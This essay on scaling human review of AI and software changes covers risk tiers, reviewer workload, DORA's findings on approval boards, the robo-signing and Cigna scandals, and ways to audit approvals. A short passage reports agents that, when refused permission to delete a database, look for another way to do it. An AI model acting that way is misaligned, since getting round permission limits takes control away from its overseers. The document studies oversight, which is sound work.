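A rule that is too lax is more dangerous because nobody notices the effect. Suppose it wrongly passes one harmful request every day. On average, Duarte will first check one on the tenth day, after nine others have gone ahead, and there is a 35% chance that she will have checked none by the end of that day. She may also miss the problem in a 15-minute check. Checking a fifth of the 34 would halve the expected delay but raise her workload to 94% of capacity. When she does find a harmful request, she should suspend the rule that passed it and look for earlier requests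 like it, since there are probably several more.

Imperfect sorting can still be better than hurrying through everything. For illustration, suppose Duarte catches 70% of serious faults in a full review, 50% in a 15-minute check and 25% in 7.5 minutes. If the rule sends a share *s* of the faulty requests to full review, she catches

0.7s + 0.1 × 0.5 × (1 − s)

This is better than 25% once *s* exceeds about 31%. Choosing 6 of the 40 requests at random would send 15% of the faulty ones to full review, so the rule has to be clearly better than chance, but it doesn't have to be close to perfect.

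*Implementing technology change*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, has evidence on how well firms classify their technology changes. It covers more than a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Changes the firms classed as major led to an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes, so the classification was informative. But major changes caused only about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents. The other four-fifths, roughly, came from lower categories because those contained so many more changes. These incidents may have been milder on average, but an organisation that never checks its lower tiers will learn little about where most of its incidents start.

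Risk tiers also give requesters a reason to choose whichever label suits them. Emergency changes, which skip or shorten some of the usual steps, made up 3% to 5% of all changes in the FCA's sample, but almost 20% at some firms. Old technology that often breaks may explain part of the difference, but it is still safer to base the tier on facts that requesters cannot easily distort. For example, "Does this change affect any answer about a dose?" is a better question than "Is this change low-risk?"

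### What the DORA research found about approval boards

Many companies used to send every software change to a *change advisory board*, a committee outside the team that wrote the code. The best-known evidence against this practice comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build software. In its 2019 research, summarised in *Streamlining change approval*, DORA found that approval by an outside board or a senior manager was associated with worse delivery performance. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

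According to DORA, slow approval leads teams to release their changes in large batches, which are more likely to fail. It recommends review by a colleague, along with automated tests and monitoring that detect bad changes quickly.

The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against boards than it seems. DORA counts speed as part of performance, so a slow approval step lowers a company's score partly by definition. Companies with fragile systems may also have set up boards because their changes kept failing. The finding on failed changes is stronger evidence against boards, since their purpose is to prevent such failures.

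Later research mostly agrees that boards should not see everything. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending all changes to a board did not correlate with availability or the rate of failed changes, although effective change management in general correlated strongly with better availability. In the FCA's sample, boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none in 2019. The FCA therefore questioned whether the boards worked. But as with permission requests, a high approval rate could also mean that most of the changes were sound, perhaps because teams prepared them carefully for the board.

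By 2025, DORA's surveys found that AI use was associated with more software delivered, which had not been true a year earlier, but also with more instability (RedMonk, 2025). Google Cloud (2025) interprets this to mean that more changes lead to instability where a company lacks strong automated tests and fast feedback. DORA advises organisations to build these tests as well as abolish their approval boards.

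For AI releases, the findings are a good reason not to send every reworded instruction to a committee, but they don't justify removing the committee from major releases. Reid and colleagues call software something of an exception among uses of AI agents, because programs can check the results and errors show up quickly. A wrong answer about a medicine may go unnoticed for months, and a developer cannot take back published weights. Even DORA keeps a role for boards in decisions that trade speed against business risk.

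### Standing approvals and batches

The rules that let 34 requests through are an example of a *standing approval*, which is consent in advance to a defined kind of change. Dr Lang might allow clinic managers to update opening hours and telephone numbers until 31 December, with each change logged under the number of his approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar limits for AI agents, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need judgement, but they did not test this.

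A standing approval creates a new risk, because twenty small changes can each stay within its limits and together produce a system that nobody has reviewed. It therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each change. For example, it could end after 20 changes or on its expiry date, whichever comes first, and Duarte would then review the system as it stands.

Reviewing similar requests together can also save time. If five clinics want the same new instruction, Duarte might need 20 minutes to understand the issue and 10 minutes to check each clinic. That is 70 minutes in total, while reviewing them separately would take 150. Mitchell and colleagues suggest something similar for agents, which would finish a whole task and then show the user all the changes at once.

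However, a reviewer can easily overlook one bad item in a batch of good ones. Batching also seems to conflict with findings from DORA and the FCA that smaller, more frequent releases went better. The conflict disappears if Duarte reads the five requests together but decides on each one separately, and the clinics start using the change on different days. A fault found at the first clinic can then halt the rollout to the other four.

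### Rotation and shared queues

Rotating reviewers between tasks may reduce habituation, though it does not increase capacity. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, enforced breaks, and shifts for long-running work, again without testing these measures. Since the Swedish nurses showed almost no sign of decision fatigue during normal shifts, reducing habituation is a better reason to rotate reviewers than preventing tiredness.

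Rotating reviewers reduces expertise. If a pharmacist who is new to the system needs 45 minutes for each request, she can review fewer than 7 a day instead of 10 until she has learned the work. Bringing in a new person every month could lose more through inexperience than it gains in fresh attention, so it makes sense to change only one of several reviewers at a time.

Two reviewers should share a queue. If each can handle 10 requests a day and receives 9, the mean time to a decision is one day with separate queues and about half a day with a shared one, because neither reviewer is idle while the other has a backlog. The software should assign the next request automatically, or clinics will wait for whichever reviewer they think is more lenient.

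### Better summaries and AI-assisted review

A good summary takes little writing and reduces the time each request needs. If it lets Duarte do an equally careful review in 20 minutes, her capacity rises to 15 requests a day, and the mean time at 9.5 requests a day falls from two days to less than a fifth of a day. But there is little evidence that summaries preserve the quality of decisions, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which explanations from AI systems increased misplaced trust.

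A summary can also lead all its readers to make the same errors, as with the two approvers who relied on the same summary. It should therefore start with the failed tests and any changes since the last approval, and link to the raw results. Duarte should occasionally work from the raw results alone to find out what the summary leaves out.

AI can help by checking requests before a person sees them. In Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions*, an analysis of 1,110 survey responses from Google engineers, some complained that AI lets authors write code faster while reviewers must still check all of it. Baolin and Harvey recommend giving the AI's criticism to authors while they are still working. Although the paper does not mention it, this lets the author fix obvious faults before Duarte sees the request, without showing her an AI judgment that might bias her own.

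Letting the AI's approval replace a person's is riskier. Naito objects that a checker which sometimes errs needs checking itself, so approval based on an unverified one "certifies what has not been reviewed". This objection is strong if nobody has tested the checker, but weaker if its error rate is known, since hospitals rely on imperfect instruments every day. Before using an AI checker, the hospital could run it on the 400 past questions from its first test and count the errors it missed. The hospital should also avoid a checker built on the same model as the drafting system, because it might miss the same errors that the drafting system makes.

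### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened at a software company when requests grew faster than review capacity. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Its main comparisons use the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

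Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
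| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues found no visible collapse in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat despite its small decline, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. They also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. Bug fixes were more common in the following week, but so were new features, and the difference between the two increases was only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

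This is useful evidence that volume can rise without visibly lowering quality, even when people review less of it. But the measures are weak. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and a company reverts a change only after someone notices a fault. He and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so an older organisation might have fared worse.

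Before the increase, the company finished nine out of ten pull requests that received a substantive human review within about 63 hours. This rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall delays fell again mainly because the company sent fewer changes through careful human review. Like Duarte, it reduced the load by sorting, but He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to monitor which code people no longer read.

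Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) claims that across the companies it studied "volume is up, quality is down", though Faros sells tools for measuring engineering work, so it has an interest in finding a problem. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active people caused most of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate dropped from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories active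 throughout the period, it dropped to 40%. A company-wide average could easily hide a group like this, so it is worth calculating the load and review rate separately for the heaviest users.

### Limiting what enters the queue

Hiring more reviewers is the obvious answer to overload, but it may not last. Naito calculates that if the load grows 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years:

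ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6

Even a one-time 95% cut in the load would postpone it by only 11.4 years, whereas a limit on submissions can stop the growth. Naito gives the example of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, which in 2026 limited each submitter to two papers a month.

His argument is theoretical and concerns fields where anyone can submit, such as patents and scientific publishing. A hospital controls who can submit requests, and its managers can talk to a clinic that sends too many. But a staff of the same size can still produce far more with AI tools than it did before, as the software company's did.

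A daily cap on full reviews, say eight for Duarte, protects the time for each one, but clinics may combine several changes into one request to stay under it. Naito proposes capping the total workload instead, estimated from features anyone can count. For example, a patent application with three claims and ten pages takes much less work than one with fifty claims and 120 pages. Duarte could similarly count the changes, patient groups and pages of evidence in each request, though Naito has not tested his scoring method against real review times.

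The hospitals could also stop accepting requests when the queue is full. If Duarte still receives 9.5 requests a day but the system holds at most ten, including the one she is working on, then under the same assumptions as before it turns away about 7% of requests. The mean time to a decision on the rest falls from two days to about half a day. That is a good tradeoff if the clinics can try again next week. At 40 requests a day, however, the system would turn away about three-quarters of them, so limiting the queue cannot replace sorting.

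When the queue is closed, some clinics will make changes without asking or call them emergencies. The system should therefore block unapproved changes automatically, and the hospitals need a separate route for urgent safety repairs. Above all, requests must wait when the queue is full. If they counted as approved after two days without an answer, clinics could get any change through by sending enough requests.

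### The dispute over run-time approvals

Some security leaders would go further than these measures and drop most human approvals of individual agent actions. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* that people who repeatedly approve such actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. He compares them to emergency-room nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less careful after weeks of false alarms.

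Brandwine would replace repeated approval with "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the log shows whom it acted for. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum level of access, and further limits depend on the task. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, similarly describes cybersecurity as moving towards AI-led defence that people oversee. IBM wants human accountability at every stage of AI development and warns that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", presumably because the approver takes the blame for a system they could not really control.

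Accountability does little for a patient who has already received a wrong dose. It may make the person who deploys an agent more careful, but the agent does not fear losing its job, as Brandwine himself points out. He also describes agents that fixate on deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it. When told they lack permission, they look for another way to do it. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service worked much better, but he does not claim that any of Amazon's safeguards is foolproof.

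Mitchell and colleagues hold that people must still approve consequential actions as they arise, because agents can combine steps in more ways than anyone can test before release. They also warn that developers may use approvals as training data. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, later systems may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim. They say the objection that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

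An approval step is not useful just because it exists. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to identify four things effective oversight needs: knowledge of what the system can do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. A permission button gives reviewers some control and a chance to use it, but a reviewer who does not understand the command on the screen still lacks the knowledge to make a sensible decision.

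The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues do not defend constant permission requests, and Brandwine wants limits on agents. They differ over whether a person who is asked only about serious actions would add much to a good automated rule. The Claude Code experiment is discouraging, but its testers had no warning that a serious decision was coming, so it does not show how an informed approver would do with three serious requests a day and half an hour for each.

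Until someone tests that, it seems wise to keep human approval for irreversible actions that could cause serious harm. If an automated rule failed on one of these, the harm would be permanent, and reviewing three such requests a day would take only 90 minutes. For actions that are easy to reverse, monitoring and a quick way to undo them are probably better than requests that people approve by reflex.

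At the hospital, this would mean letting the system send replies about opening hours without a nurse's approval while she continues to read every draft about medicines. If 70 of her hundred daily drafts were about opening hours, she could spend more than three times as long on each of the others. But removing her from those 70 lets the system do more on its own, so it is a new deployment decision. Lang would need to see how often nurses had corrected such drafts, and a reviewer would need to check that the system could reliably tell a question about opening hours from one that also mentions a medicine.

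## Checking whether recorded approvals reflect real review

Even if an organisation asks people to approve fewer things, it still has to find out whether they examine what they approve. Signatures alone prove little. In two American scandals, one over home loans and one over health insurance, companies had signatures on huge numbers of decisions that the signers had barely looked at.

### Robo-signing

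In many American states, a lender needs a court's permission to take a house from a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender usually supports its request with an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms the details of the debt from personal knowledge. In 2010, lawyers for homeowners showed that employees of several large mortgage companies had signed these statements without checking them. Journalists called this *robo-signing*.

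The best-known signer led a document team at GMAC Mortgage. He testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month and did not know first-hand whether his affidavits were true. That is about one a minute over 170 working hours, if he did nothing else. A retired lawyer in Maine, defending a homeowner without pay, exposed the practice by questioning him under oath. The affidavits had looked normal, and courts had accepted them.

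GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, but it called the problem procedural and maintained that the facts in the affidavits were accurate. In the Maine case, the judge withdrew his ruling against the homeowner and awarded her legal costs. In February 2012, five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement also covered other abuses.

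Courts ask for an affidavit so that somebody will catch errors, such as a wrong sum or a loan that belongs to another bank. GMAC's reply may have been right about most borrowers, but nobody was looking for the exceptions.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, a health insurer that covers 18 million people. Software checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If there was no match, a company doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

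One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which is about 40 hours of work at 1.2 seconds each. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, or full-time work for about 30 people over the same period.

A patient, himself a physician, became suspicious when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test. He appealed and lost, then won before an outside reviewer seven months after the test. One reversed claim could not show how Cigna's doctors worked, but journalists learned this from former employees and from a company spreadsheet that tracked how many cases each doctor cleared. The spreadsheet figures, which Cigna had collected to measure speed, turned out to be the best evidence about the quality of review.

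Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payments, that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that patients had already received the care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

The former executive who developed the system defended it better, saying that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. If the list was sound, many of the denials may have been correct. Cigna could then have recorded that a rule had decided the claim and named whoever approved the rule, as with a standing approval. A doctor's signature instead implied a medical judgement, which many states require before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. A former official told the journalists that the legal department had cleared the idea.

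Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, arguing that it had failed to give their insurance claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed. The ruling did not settle whether the practice was lawful.

Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers also wrote to the company. ProPublica reported that she cited a reversal rate of about 80% for appealed denials of advance permission, and that she suggested patients might be paying for care their insurance should cover. That percentage cannot be the error rate for all denials, because people tend to appeal when they expect to win. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a denial from this system. Estimating how often the system was wrong would take a random sample of all denials, including those that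 patients accepted.

### Checks an auditor can run

Both cases were obvious once somebody had counted. Weak review at a hospital or an AI developer will rarely be so extreme. An auditor has to combine several checks, because each one can produce a false alarm and people can game all of them. These checks are possible only if the approval records contain exact times, versions, names and conditions.

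| Check | Innocent explanation for a bad result | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time against length of evidence | The reviewer read a printed copy or already knew an earlier draft | Leaving the file open over lunch |
| Approval rate by reviewer and over time | One reviewer gets easier requests, or the requests have improved | Rejecting a few harmless requests to look strict |
| Conditions closed on schedule | The vendor was late, and someone with authority extended the deadline | Setting easy conditions, or marking them closed without doing the work |
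| Approvals dated after launch | The director approved an urgent safety repair by phone and wrote it up that evening | Backdating the approval, or calling the launch a "pilot" |
| Releases with no approval | A standing approval covers the release | Giving a new model the name of an approved one |
| Blind re-review | Two careful people can disagree | Steering easy files into the sample |

Review time can show that someone did not read the evidence more reliably than it can show that they did. A 60-page test report with 400 words a page takes about an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute. If a reviewer first opened it ten minutes before signing, she cannot have read it all, though she may have needed only the pages that had changed. At the hospital, Maria Duarte had the evidence on medicine questions for ten days before she signed, but that doesn't show whether she spent two full days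 on it or a quarter of an hour.

The auditor can learn more from evidence of the reviewer's work, such as a question to the preparer or a request for another test. Duarte's objection included an upper limit for the error rate on anticoagulants, which she could not have calculated without knowing how many drafts the hospital had tested. A minimum reading time would be a poor substitute, because reviewers would soon learn to leave the window open without reading.

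Approval rates can rise for good or bad reasons, and they are more informative when software assigns requests to reviewers at random. Suppose two reviewers each get 40 randomly assigned requests, and one approves 38 while the other approves 30. If they applied the same standard, a gap at least this large would occur only about one time in 40. The auditor can be fairly confident that their standards differ, but she doesn't know whose is better. To help find out, she could have a third person review some of both reviewers' requests without seeing their decisions.

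To check whether a condition was met, the auditor should look for the work itself. Ruth Bailey had until 31 July to test 300 more questions about anticoagulants. A dated file with 300 results is much stronger evidence that she did so than a tick beside the condition. If the file is missing, the auditor should find out whether the clinic manager switched the questions off that day. The auditor should also be suspicious if an organisation sets dozens of conditions and never misses one, because the conditions may have been too easy.

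To find late or missing approvals, the auditor needs data that the launch team does not control. She can identify late approvals by comparing the time of each approval with the time in the system's log when it first answered a real patient. To find systems with no approval, she needs a list of the systems in use. Invoices from AI vendors and cloud providers are a good source for this list because unapproved systems still have to be paid for.

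In a *blind re-review*, a second reviewer sees the evidence as it stood at the time, but not the first reviewer's decision or what happened afterwards. The outcome is withheld because a reviewer who knows that a patient received a wrong dose will find the warning signs obvious. The auditor should choose the files at random after the decisions have been made, so that nobody can prepare particular ones for inspection. If the reviewers disagree, they should compare their reasons before anyone calls the first decision a mistake.

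### Planted faults and repeat reviews

The most direct way to measure review is to plant known faults and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the group of hospitals slips 20 faulty files into the normal queue, and reviewers catch 14. The estimate is 70%, but 20 files are few, so the true rate could be quite different. A common method, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

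Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of files, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the range is about 48% to 85%, so the hospitals cannot tell whether their reviewers miss half of such faults or only one in seven. If reviewers caught 17 of 20 the following year, the improvement could easily be chance. If they caught the same 70% of 80 files, the range would narrow to about 59% to 79%.

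At 30 minutes each, even 20 planted files would take ten hours, which is all of Duarte's reviewing time for two days. Someone must also ensure that no planted fault reaches a patient, for example by having the software block those files whatever the reviewer decides. It is fair to tell reviewers that these tests happen without telling them when.

The result of a planted-fault check applies only to faults like the planted ones. A wrong dose that stands out on the page is much easier to catch than a missing test, so an organisation that plants only obvious faults will overestimate how well its reviewers catch the others. The check must also include files without faults, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would score 100%.

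Re-reviewing real approvals avoids the problem of artificial faults but has its own difficulty. Suppose a second reviewer examines 60 approvals drawn at random and finds nothing wrong. The formula behind Duarte's objection gives an upper limit for the true fault rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

About one approval in 20 could still be faulty. In a group of hospitals with 2,000 approvals a year, that would be nearly 100.

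Even this limit is too optimistic, because it assumes the second reviewer never misses a fault. If she catches 70%, as in the planted test, the limit rises to about 7% (4.9 divided by 0.7). If her true rate is 48%, at the bottom of the range, it rises to about 10%. A clean re-review is hard to interpret unless the organisation knows how often its re-reviewers catch faults.

### Reconstructing a single release

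An AI developer with four major releases a year cannot rely on these statistics. If a perfect re-reviewer found no fault in any of the four, the formula's upper limit on the fault rate would still be 53%. Ten years of releases with no faults found would lower that limit to about 7%, but by then the models, the tests and most of the staff would have changed. Planting faults is also impractical, because the approvers of a flagship model would probably notice a fake release.

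The developer can instead study one decision in depth, as investigators do after an accident. At the hospital, an auditor might choose the release for medicine questions. Before she learns how the release turned out, she reads the saved evidence and writes down what she would have wanted to know before approving it. Then she builds a timeline from file logs, calendars and messages, and compares it with the times in the record.

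Next she traces the stated reasons back to the evidence. To check Dr Lang's statement that nurses had caught both wrong doses in the test, she finds the two drafts and the nurses' corrections. She also compares what the testers knew with what reached Lang. This step could have revealed the problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, where testers' doubts carried less weight than the metrics.

She then interviews Bailey, Duarte and Lang separately. If the interview takes place within a few weeks of the approval and Lang cannot explain Duarte's objection without the file, he probably gave it little thought. She can also ask him which result would have made him refuse. An approver who cannot think of one would probably have approved whatever the tests showed.

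People can rehearse their answers, and one careful decision does not prove that the next was careful. The auditor should therefore wait until after launch to choose which releases to examine, favoring those with dissent, a rushed timetable or an exemption from the normal process. Adding a randomly chosen release makes it harder for a team to guess which ones she will ignore.

Anthropic has promised a limited version of this for some of its own decisions. When it starts using a model internally between two of its Risk Reports, its Responsible Scaling Policy requires the next report to describe how it made that decision and whether the decision still appears reasonable in light of new information. Otherwise, nobody might look at the decision again. But how an approval turns out depends partly on luck, so the description of how Anthropic decided is better evidence of real review than the later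 judgment of whether the decision was reasonable.

### Anthropic's compliance review

Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. It says the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a Risk Report and sent it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without finding out whether either had read it closely.

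No such review appears to be public. Anthropic's update log for the policy, last changed in May 2026, does not list one, and the clause requiring the review does not require Anthropic to publish it. One may have taken place in private. If so, Anthropic could release a short summary of what the reviewer checked and which commitments Anthropic had missed, with little risk of revealing secrets.

Such a summary might resemble an earlier self-assessment from October 2024, in which Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy in the first year. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. A purely procedural review might easily catch the late evaluations, which anyone can find by checking dates, but miss the weak tests,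 which take an expert to notice and could matter far more to an approver.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the Risk Reports but object that Anthropic still largely reports on itself. It sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they call "grading its own homework". The policy partly remedies this by having Anthropic share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, some of whom would probably notice if a report misdescribed their work.

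### Outside evaluators and audit laws

Evaluators who work inside a company are better placed to reconstruct a decision. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators will be able to follow decisions about how it builds and deploys models, speak to employees and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. It adds that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

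Six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, now have access to Anthropic's internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment staff have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. METR cannot see legally privileged information, which could matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safety board, because a company might withhold a lawyer's opinion that a model may skip review.

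METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is an outside review of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It does not cover whether the company's approvers did their work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions and disclose where the redactions affected them. An audit of approvals should be easier to publish, because details such as when an executive opened a test report are of little use to a competitor.

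Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of AI developers from 2028, so no developer has had to produce one yet. California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of auditors. A registry can help companies and officials check who an auditor is, but a registered auditor can still depend on the company it audits. As the Gujarat experiment suggests, the independence rules in such laws should cover who chooses and pays the auditor and who can offer it more work, as well as who owns shares.

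The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that in September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers proposed minimum conditions for evaluators. The conditions are that no frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant business with those companies, and that its pay does not depend on its findings. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still soften a report in the hope of a new contract. CNA reports that experts are also concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

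Evaluators currently have different funding arrangements. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it thinks funding should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Direct payment is hard to reconcile with the rule against financial dependence unless the fees are a small share of the evaluator's income.

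The hospitals can arrange an audit for a few days' pay. Each year the board's committee could choose one release without consulting Lang and hire a pharmacist from an unconnected hospital to reconstruct how it was approved. She would need the file logs and the right to interview staff alone. Lang could correct factual errors in her draft, but the committee should receive it before he does so that it can see what he asked her to change.
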